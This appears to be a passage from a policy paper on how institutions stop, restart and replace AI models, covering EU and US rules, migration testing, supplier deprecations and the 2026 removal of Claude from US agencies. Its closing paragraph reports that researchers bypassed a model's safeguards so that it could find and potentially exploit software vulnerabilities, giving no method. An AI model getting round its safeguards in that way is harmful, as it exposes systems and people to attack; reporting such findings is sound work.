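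If the benefits office were in the EU, its scoring system would probably count as high-risk, and Article 26 could conflict with the office's own calculations. With only five reviewers, managers following the cost rule would keep the system running if the chance of a fault was 10%. But a 10% chance that the system is cutting off honest claimants could well be a "reason to consider" that it presents a risk under Article 26, which makes no exception for an office that can't cope without its system. The Act leaves some room for judgement, because its definition of risk, borrowed from product-safety law, covers only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. That definition covers harm from the system, though, not harm from stopping it. An office that has run down its fallback could be legally obliged to stop the system and have a growing backlog 18 days later.

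The Act doesn't specify who within the deployer may order the suspension or how the deployer should find the risk. Perez points out that the deployer has to judge the system against instructions that the provider wrote. The rules about communication are more detailed. Deployers must tell providers, providers must tell their other customers, and reports of serious incidents must reach the authority within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. OpenAI's training run in September, which continued long after the alarm, shows that such confirmation is needed.

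Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The original maker must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but under the Act this duty mainly covers help with proving that the system meets the rules. The hospital's contract should therefore also require the maker to help stop the system.

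### Banks and their suppliers

Bank rules cover leaving a supplier more fully than stopping a model. In April 2026, American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to keep a list of their models, compare predictions with what happened, and have independent experts challenge the results.

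If a model gets worse, the guidance suggests adjusting its output, recalibrating it or redeveloping it. It doesn't discuss withdrawing the model or doing the work without one, and it mentions continuity only as a benefit of good documentation. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls. It therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that drafts replies to applicants. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, mentions a planned request for information on the excluded systems, so more specific advice may follow.

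A second American document, advisory like the guidance on models, covers banks' suppliers, including technology companies. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) reports that this document replaced the separate guidance of three agencies. It advises banks to plan for the end of a contract, whether they move the work to another supplier, take it in-house or give it up. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and three other trade groups still cited it in May 2026 when they proposed changes to how banks manage supplier risks.

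The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients a worse service. It must also document and test its exit plans, identify alternatives, and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

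DORA doesn't single out AI, but an AI system that a supplier runs for a bank would normally be such a service. The duty is stronger than anything in the AI Act about what happens after a stop. But a bank could meet it with a well-tested plan to switch AI suppliers and still have too few people to do the work by hand.

### American advice and a bill

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Under its provision MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended, and should make someone responsible for using them. Under GOVERN 1.7, they should have procedures to decommission systems safely, without creating new risks. An institution could use the two provisions as headings for its own plan, but would have to supply the details.

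In July 2026, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require some developers to maintain the ability to shut down their technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow, suspend or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident. Defying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

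The bill isn't law. After its introduction it went to a House subcommittee, and two weeks later one of its sponsors called for Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress still hadn't enacted it when Perez revised his paper on 4 October.

The duties would fall on developers, but an order could also cut off hospitals, banks and agencies that had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill worries businesses that need continuous service. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

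### After the switch

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a "safe state" but doesn't define one. The definition matters because shutting a system down can make it dangerous. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire and shut the engine down, which also cut the supply of air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's regulators responded with new rules on how crews must secure a parked train.

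A scoring system can also keep doing harm after it is switched off. If the benefits office stops scoring claims but leaves payments on hold for everyone already flagged, honest claimants still go unpaid. Its stop procedure should specify what happens to flagged claims, unsent letters and half-finished reviews. The AI Act mentions backup plans as one way for a provider to make a system robust, but it doesn't require the deployer to show that its staff can do the work without the system.

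Evidence is easy to lose during a stop. Cutting the power can destroy the logs that would explain what went wrong, and reinstalling an older version can overwrite the faulty one. Perez found no binding rule that fully specifies what an institution must preserve. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider to store the relevant records when it stops a service over a major security threat. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the model and its operating data.

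Some general duties in the AI Act help. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Neither duty covers everything an institution would need. Besides the logs, it should save the model version, the threshold, the input data, the decisions staff made and a list of the people affected, who may be owed redress. Otherwise it may have to search old backup tapes, as Brigham and Women's Hospital did.

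Restarting gets even less attention. Perez found no AI law or standard that says who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Aviation has had such rules for years. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order set no return date. The agency lifted it in November 2020, after specifying corrections that airlines had to make to each aircraft before it flew again. The return depended on removing the danger, not on how long the stop had lasted or whether the accident investigation was finished.

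An institution can borrow this approach by writing down the conditions for a restart when it orders the stop. It should name someone to check them, preferably not the person who most wants the system back. In the benefits office, the conditions might include running the repaired system on the claims it got wrong and a random sample of others, then restoring one function at a time. The right conditions depend on the reason for the stop. At Michigan, nurses had too many alerts to handle, so a more accurate model would not have justified turning the alerts back on unless it also sent fewer.

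## Replacing one model with another

Some models aren't worth repairing, and suppliers withdraw others that work well. If the work still needs a model, the institution has to put in a new one while cases keep arriving. A careful replacement takes seven steps.

| Step | What to choose | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record what the old system does in practice | Which outputs, users and workarounds to count | The new system meets the specification, but staff lose something the specification never mentioned |
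| 2. Build a test set from real cases | Which cases to include, and who decides the right answers | The new model does badly on a kind of case that the test left out |
| 3. Run the new model unseen on live cases | How long to run it, and which counts to watch | Data go missing, or the model flags more cases than staff can handle |
| 4. Run both models in parallel | How many cases staff will follow up from each | There are too few cases to tell the models apart |
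| 5. Reset the thresholds | How much work staff can take, and which errors matter most | The team keeps the old number because it is familiar |
| 6. Change over by stages | The size of each stage, and the results that allow the next | The team moves on because the calendar says so |
| 7. Keep the old model available for a stated time | An end date, and a person who can order a return | Someone deletes it before the slowest problem appears |

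Besides a list of the old system's users, the institution needs figures from ordinary weeks showing how many cases that system flags, how often staff overrule it and how often it gives no answer. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later complaint concerns a problem that came with the new model or one that existed before it.

The test set should include cases the old model didn't flag. Institutions often confirm outcomes only for the cases it flagged, so a test built from those records alone would favour a new model that flags the same cases.

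An institution can use an unseen run, like the three months Duke gave Sepsis Watch, to check whether the data arrive and how many cases the new model would flag, but not whether the flags are right, because nobody follows them up. In the parallel run, staff therefore handle cases flagged by either model, preferably without knowing which model flagged them.

The size of a stage determines what the institution can learn from it. If the invented benefits office gave a new model a tenth of its claims for a month, the model would flag about 40, which is enough to reveal a broken link between two programs but far too few to measure an error rate. With half the claims, it would flag about 200 in a month.

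The old model should stay available until the people who use its output least often have completed a full cycle of work with the new one. In the office, those people are the auditors, who take a sample once a year. Keeping the old model for a year may be too expensive, in which case a more realistic minimum is one month, the cycle of the finance department's forecast.

### The same accuracy, different claimants

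Suppose the office is replacing its scoring model. The old model flags 5,000 claims a year, which is all its investigators can handle. The unseen run shows that the new model would flag 9,000 at the same threshold. If the office kept that threshold, it would end the first year with a backlog of 4,000 claims, or nearly ten months' work.

The new model flags 4,000 more claims because it gives more of them a high score, which doesn't mean that more claims are wrong. The office therefore raises the threshold until the new model also flags 5,000.

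When the managers compare the two lists, they find only 3,000 claims on both. The new model would send 2,000 claimants to the investigators whom the old one would have left alone, and another 2,000 would no longer face investigation. This could happen even if the two models were equally accurate:

| Which model flags the claim | Claims | Wrong claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 | 800 | 2,200 |
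| Old model only | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| New model only | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

Each model finds 1,000 wrong claims and flags 4,000 honest ones, so any measure that only counts right and wrong answers is the same for both. Yet 1,800 honest people would face an investigation because the office changed its software. The managers should find out who these people are before the changeover. If most of them are self-employed or speak little English, the office may have a fairness problem that doesn't show up in the accuracy figure.

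The investigators' work would change too, since two in five of their files would be ones they wouldn't have seen under the old model. If those files took 50% longer, perhaps because irregular earnings need more documents, the investigators could handle only about 4,170 claims a year and the office would have to raise the threshold again. The team leader who gives low-scoring claims to trainees would also have to check that low scores still meant easy claims.

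A parallel run can show which model's extra flags are better, but it needs more investigators' time than the office has. In three months the two models would flag 1,750 different claims between them, and the investigators can handle 1,250. They could check all 750 that both models flag and a random 250 from each model's remaining 500. If a tenth of each group were wrong, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points, so the office could rule out only a large difference between the models.

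The managers should report the overlap alongside the accuracy, because the overlap shows how many people the change will affect. Differences in which claims the models pick are not a reason to keep the old model, since a new one that picked exactly the same claims would hardly be worth buying.

### What people fit to a language model

People adapt their instructions, software and habits to the way a language model answers, and the model usually has no threshold they can reset.

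The written instructions, or *prompt*, often contain sentences that someone added to stop one model making a particular mistake. These may be useless or harmful with another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on others. On a 400-question reasoning test, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.4%, but about one answer in ten differed from the one the same model gave with its usual prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) ran a similar test with prompts cut to the shortest versions that still worked. Most also worked on other models, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

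The format of a model's output can matter more than its wording, because many institutions feed the output into another program that expects an exact layout. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Verint, a customer-service software company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million queries a month, mostly for call-centre staff. Verint rejected two OpenAI models because they couldn't produce the required layout consistently. A third model, Qwen3-32B, had the same trouble until the engineers added examples to the prompt.

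Verint also wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, since a confident wrong answer is worse for a customer than "I don't know". Its engineers dropped any candidate that declined much more often than the old model, but they set no similar limit on declining less often. On Verint's own test questions, the old model, Claude 3 Haiku, declined 11.7% of the time, and the new one, Qwen3-32B, declined 3.2%. The new model was also right more often, by an estimated 10 percentage points, so the lower rate was probably an improvement. Still, staff who are used to looking up one answer in nine themselves will now get more answers that look complete, and will have to judge whether they are right.

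Verint's prompt was not much of an obstacle to changing models. The engineers tried to adapt it to another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand, with Amazon's tool and with an automatic optimiser. None of the adapted prompts was clearly better than the original, which was written for Claude 3 Haiku. The company chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for processing files. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best estimated accuracy, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region where Verint had customers.

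Users' habits are harder to test. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users on getting used to a different manner, but says its strategies can't fully reproduce the experience of a particular model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a "passionate user movement" to preserve that model. Apart from any attachment, people who use a model every day learn where it goes wrong and check those places. After a replacement, they may keep checking the same places while the new model makes its errors elsewhere. The size of this effect is unknown, because the Verint team measured answers and not what staff did with them.

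### Better on average and worse on some questions

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured how much an upgrade changes answers to individual questions. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name in the requests. They asked each question 50 times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

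| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
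| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 did reliably worse than the model it replaced on one in twelve of the instruction-following questions. An institution that looked only at the averages would still have accepted the upgrade, which would have been a mistake if those questions resembled its most common task.

Almost all of the drop in instruction-following from GPT-5.5 to Sol was due to formatting. The drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring allowed small differences in layout. A person reading the answers might see no decline, but a program that needs the exact layout would fail more often.

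Asking each question once is a poor way to find where a new model does reliably worse than the old one. When Xu and Wu drew a single answer per question from each model, only 87 of the 202 reliable declines across all their comparisons appeared as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 right answers turned wrong on questions with no reliable decline. A team with a limited budget may therefore learn more by asking its most important questions many times than by asking many questions once.

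The percentages are probably higher than most institutions would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and left out easier ones. They also studied only one company's models.

Automatic marking adds another source of error. On Verint's own questions, the best marking method Casey and colleagues tried passed about 38% of the answers that human assessors had judged wrong. The researchers marked a sample by hand to estimate how often the automatic method erred, then adjusted the comparison to account for those errors. Without this correction, a team could mistake a model that gives more plausible answers for one that gives more accurate answers.

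### How much notice suppliers give

An institution that runs its own model can take as long as it likes to replace it. When a supplier runs the model, requests fail after the retirement date, so the notice period limits how much testing the institution can do before it switches.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* state each company's minimum periods. Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026) also describes Google's policy and the terms for preview versions.

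| Supplier | Minimum notice for general models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews, and less if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Publishes dates before which it won't retire current models |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, published at release | At least two weeks for previews |

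These terms can change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gave the minimum as six months, subject to a footnote. They can also depend on who sells the model. According to Microsoft's *Model retirements*, a model bought through Azure gets a retirement date 18 months after launch, although Microsoft can retire it sooner over a security or compliance problem. A government can also order a change regardless of what the supplier promised, as happened to US agencies that used Claude.

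Regulated institutions may need much longer than 60 days. Few figures have been published for how long revalidation takes, so the timetable here is illustrative. If the benefits office used a hosted language model, it might allow 3 weeks for tests, 4 for the unseen run, 13 for the parallel run, 2 for thresholds and approval, and 6 for the staged changeover, a total of 28 weeks. With Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice, the old model would be retired less than two weeks into the parallel run. Even six months' notice would be about two weeks too short. To keep the old model available for three months after the changeover, the office would need to start 41 weeks before the retirement date.

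The office would therefore have to start when a suitable successor came out, because it can't wait for the notice. Anthropic says it has deprecated most models around a year after release, and Casey and colleagues report a cycle of roughly 12 months. At that rate the office would spend more than half of every year replacing its model.

Preparation shortens the work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moved its software between models. Engineers ran a standing set of tests on the new model, rewrote the prompts that failed, and checked that existing work still ran. The first migration took a couple of months, and this method cut the time to a couple of weeks. A regulated institution would still need time for approvals and a parallel run, however good its tests were.

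### What happens on the shutdown date

To find out whether people migrate in time, Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved projects off retired models. The timing analysis covered 3,933 changes, and two people checked a sample of 300 by hand. Kim estimated that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown.

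The checkers classed 40% of the late migrations, or roughly a third of all migrations, as repairs made after the model was no longer available. Most of the other late migrations were planned changes or tidying, some of it perhaps in projects that nobody was using, so a late migration doesn't always mean that the software had broken. The projects were open-source software, some of it presumably hobby work, and hospitals and banks may do better. However, popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones.

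In about 8% of genuine migrations, the program had hidden an error, for example by showing an apology or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Users may take such a substitute for a real answer, so an institution should make its software report failed requests to a named person.

Longer notice seems to help. Only 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API were late after a year's notice, compared with 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models after 60 to 114 days' notice. But leaving the API meant rewriting code instead of just changing a model name, which may have made people plan ahead. And 97% of migrations from one OpenAI preview model were late despite six months' notice. Across the 13 retirements with known notice periods, the link between notice and lateness fell just short of statistical significance, although an analysis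 of the individual changes found a strong link.

Migrations were late about as often with a connecting layer between application and model as without one. Kim found a layer in only 3% of migrations, and 70% of those were late. Kim also concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller, but the study's medians don't show this. Projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines of code, compared with 8 for projects without one. Larger projects may be more likely to have a layer, which would hide any reduction.

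Suppliers usually email notices of model retirements to the account holder, but Kim notes that this may be a contractor who has since left. An institution could assign an employee to check the supplier's retirement page every month, which would take very little time or money.

### Replacing a bank's transaction monitoring

Banks have to watch for money laundering. Their software flags unusual payments, investigators look into each alert, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to the authorities. Most alerts are false alarms. Baringa's *Fit-for-purpose transaction monitoring* (2021) puts the share of alerts that detect genuine threats at less than 1%. Baringa is a consultancy making the case for an overhaul, so the figure is best taken as a rough indication.

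Suppose a bank's old system, which relies on fixed rules, produces 10,000 alerts a month, and 100 of them lead to a report. The bank tests a machine-learning system on the same month's payments:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Alerts worth reporting | 100 | 110 |
| Reportable cases that only this system found | 15 | 25 |

The new system finds more reportable cases with 60% fewer alerts, but it misses 15 cases that the old one caught. Whether the bank may accept that loss depends on its supervisor. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Financial Crime Guide Changes* (2024) describes it as good practice for a bank to form "a robust judgement" about the relative usefulness of both systems before replacing one with the other. The systems needn't flag the same events, provided the bank can show that one produces better alerts overall. The bank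 should also be able to justify switching off the old system, or even a single set of its rules.

The FCA's passage on replacement doesn't prescribe a parallel run. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, would rather avoid a long one. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (Wolfsberg Group, August 2025) calls running both systems for a set period "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment". It recommends testing the new system on past data and judging it by new goals, such as how well it covers the most serious crimes. If a bank treats every difference from the old system as an error, it will reject a new system for improving on the old one.

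The group still sees some use in comparing the two. In the example, the bank would check how good the reports on the 15 missed cases were and whether another control, such as an observant employee, would have caught those cases. It would also have experts rate a sample of the new alerts.

Neither method reveals the cases that both systems miss. The bank could investigate a random sample of customers whom neither system flagged, but if one in 10,000 of them were laundering money, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of including no launderers. A bank can therefore show that a new system is better than the old one without knowing how much money laundering the new one still misses.

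The Wolfsberg Group is right that banks shouldn't aim to make the new system agree with the old one, but its members would also save money by skipping the parallel run. Past data can't show whether today's payments reach the new system or whether investigators can handle its alerts. A short live run would test both, and the bank could end it once every source of payments had gone through a full monthly cycle.

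Some payments never reach a bank's monitoring system. The FCA lists failing to carry data over smoothly, and leaving transactions out by mistake, as examples of poor practice. It fined HSBC £63.9 million for monitoring failures that lasted several years. The bank hadn't checked that the data going into its systems were complete, so it monitored millions of transactions incorrectly or not at all. It had also set some thresholds so that the rules could hardly ever detect anything. A replacement didn't cause those failures, but a bank could carry the same faults into a new system by copying its old data links and thresholds. Comparing the number of payments that leave each source with the number that arrive would reveal any that are missing. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021) similarly advises firms to review a system's settings for gaps in coverage before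 using it.

Approval can take longer than testing. The Wolfsberg Group complains that several teams within a bank examine the same model separately and sometimes give contradictory advice, so a new monitoring model takes "months instead of weeks". It wants banks to divide the checks more clearly and to weigh the risk of using an imperfect model against the risk of leaving crimes undetected. That seems reasonable when a bank is adding a model to its existing controls. Switching off the old system is riskier because the remaining controls may miss what it used to catch, so an independent check is worth some delay.

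Investigators also need preparation. When a fixed rule triggers an alert, they can see why, for instance because a customer paid in more cash than the limit. An alert from a machine-learning model may depend on many factors combined. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that language models could summarise these factors for investigators and propose what to do next. A bank that did this would have a second model to replace, possibly at 60 days' notice, and its investigators would have learned to read alerts through that model's summaries.

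## The removal of Claude from US agencies and the June 2026 model suspension

When a supplier retires a model, its customers can usually move to a newer one from the same company. US federal agencies lost that option in February 2026, when the president ordered them to stop using all Anthropic products. In June, a second government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers within hours, again without any decision by the institutions using them.

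### The February order

In July 2025 Anthropic announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. In later negotiations, the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those already using it, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out.

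Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label typically applies to companies tied to adversaries, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's promise of a "seamless transition" within six months. Anthropic called the designation legally unsound and said it would go to court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers without disrupting military operations.

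Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the president's order on 26 March, 27 days after he issued it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, then put Anthropic back on its lists. In August Lin found the broad measures "illegal and baseless", as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports.

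But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

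### Civilian agencies

Most public information about the civilian agencies comes from their statements to reporters. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* collected several in the week after the order, and FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude* added another soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, citing Reuters, names the model the State Department chose to replace Claude.

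| Agency | Use of Claude | Known alternatives | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok on trial | Migration went "easily" |
| Secret Service | Generating code | Other models in the same application | Models are "easy to change out" |
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot | Other models in the same chatbot | Moved to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
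| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support, in a test environment | None named | No effect expected |
| International Trade Administration | Planned automation of reports | None named | "No longer uses Claude" |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | None known | Would meet the six-month limit |
| Health and Human Services | Staff access to Claude, and perhaps other systems | Still to be identified | Access disabled, further steps awaiting guidance |
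| Veterans Affairs | Reviewing security incidents through a vendor's product | None known | No reply |

The first three agencies seem to have had the least trouble removing Claude, and all three had quick access to other models. The State Department had based its chatbot, StateChat, on several models, and Secret Service developers could choose another from a list. The number of users doesn't explain the difference, since thousands of State Department staff used StateChat while the Treasury had only about 100 engineers to move.

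Coding is probably also easier to move to a new model than most work. Engineers read the code a model writes and can test it, so they find out fairly soon if the new model is worse. This is harder for StateChat's users, who use it to summarise, draft and translate, because a person who can't read the original language can't easily notice a poorer translation. The Decoder calls GPT-4.1 outdated, so the department may have kept its service running but with worse answers.

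The Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration had little to remove. The personnel office said it was just starting to introduce the tool, so its assurance is easy to believe. These two cases resemble the cancelled pilots in the catalogue by Redden and colleagues more than the removal of an embedded system.

NASA's position looked worse on paper, but the two Claude chatbots in its 2025 inventory of AI uses were only a pilot and a plan. The pilot, at the Goddard Space Flight Center, was for tasks such as editing documents and explaining code. The planned chatbot, at the Langley centre, was for sensitive but unclassified information. The inventory lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 for both, and FedScoop couldn't tell whether either could use another model. Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, so NASA would probably have had to change models before long anyway.

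The Department of Health and Human Services treated direct and indirect uses differently. It switched off staff access to Claude at once, but told the chief information officers of its divisions not to change other systems that relied on Anthropic yet. Instead, they were to plan for losing those systems by "understanding dependencies" and finding alternatives. This was a sensible way to handle the indirect uses, but the planning came too late for staff who had been using Claude directly.

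Agencies also lacked a complete list of where they used Claude. FedScoop looked at the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's didn't, despite its 100 engineers. At Veterans Affairs, the security team used an Andesite AI product that reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The department's inventory happened to name Claude, but if it had named only the product or the cloud company, the dependence would not have been visible, and the agency would still have needed the vendor to make the change.

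### The Pentagon and Maven

Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems when the order came, so staff there couldn't simply switch to another. The most detailed account of what they faced is a Reuters report of 19 March, which Military Times published as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Software developers had lost Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and others expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data. One technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. These accounts cover the first three weeks of the order and come mostly from anonymous people who disliked it.

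Maven, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, appeared to be the hardest system to change. Two people familiar with it said it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to put in another model and rebuild parts of the software.

The military also has to certify software for classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If every replacement had taken that long, the Pentagon would have finished between February and August 2027.

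The Pentagon was much quicker than that. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". A spokesperson later confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, which places the announcement eight months after the designation.

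By Michael's own figures, Claude was still in some classified systems two weeks after the six-month limit ran out on 27 August. He didn't say whether the 90% counted systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth of a migration may well be the hardest. His statement about Maven also needs caution because he gave no date for the move and no measure of how well the new version worked, and he had personally negotiated with Anthropic before the dispute became public.

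Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or he may have been describing a different task. Changing the model inside software that the military has already approved could need less checking than certifying a new system. The Pentagon could also have shortened the checks, which would make the speed less reassuring, but the public accounts don't describe what testing it did.

Michael said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could have been right, because OpenAI and xAI released better models in between. Users were comparing a September ChatGPT with the Claude they remembered from spring, so their preference is weak evidence of how the removal affected their work.

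Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home was worth four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, GenAI.mil, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the model to their email. Installing Claude there wouldn't have removed those limits, so the ban doesn't explain the difference.

### Moving early or waiting

Reuters also found officials who did not expect the order to last. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting on a settlement within six months. Contractors were wondering whether to move quickly to another supplier or to leave Anthropic in a way that made it easy to return.

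Delay can save an agency money when somebody may cancel the order, even if it looks like simple reluctance. Suppose that a careful move costs an agency $2 million, a rushed one at the end of the period costs $3 million, and going back to the old model afterwards costs $1 million. Let *q* be the chance that a court or a settlement cancels the order before the deadline, and assume the agency would then want the old model.

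- Moving at once costs 2 + *q* on average, in millions, because the agency may have to pay for the return as well.
- Waiting costs 3(1 − *q*), because the agency pays nothing if the order lapses.

The two are equal when *q* is 25%. Above that, waiting is cheaper. The calculation leaves out any penalty for delay and the risk that a rushed move fails and interrupts the work, which for a targeting system would matter more than the money. An agency can reduce that risk by listing its dependencies and identifying alternatives, as Health and Human Services told its divisions to do, and by testing those alternatives while the old model is still running.

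Lin blocked the president's order a week after the report, which proved the information officer's bet right, but a Pentagon manager who had made the same bet would have been wrong.

Some civilian agencies have since moved back towards Claude. GSA announced a 40% discount on 27 October, and Health and Human Services, which had cut staff off within days of the order, said the same month that it intended to buy Claude models without inviting competing bids. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reports both. Anthropic says use across civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, but Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. Even if accurate, it doesn't show whether the agencies that left in March came back or others started using Claude.

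### The June suspension

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The US government intervened three days later.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

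The government gave no details at the time. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Bypassing them allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things.

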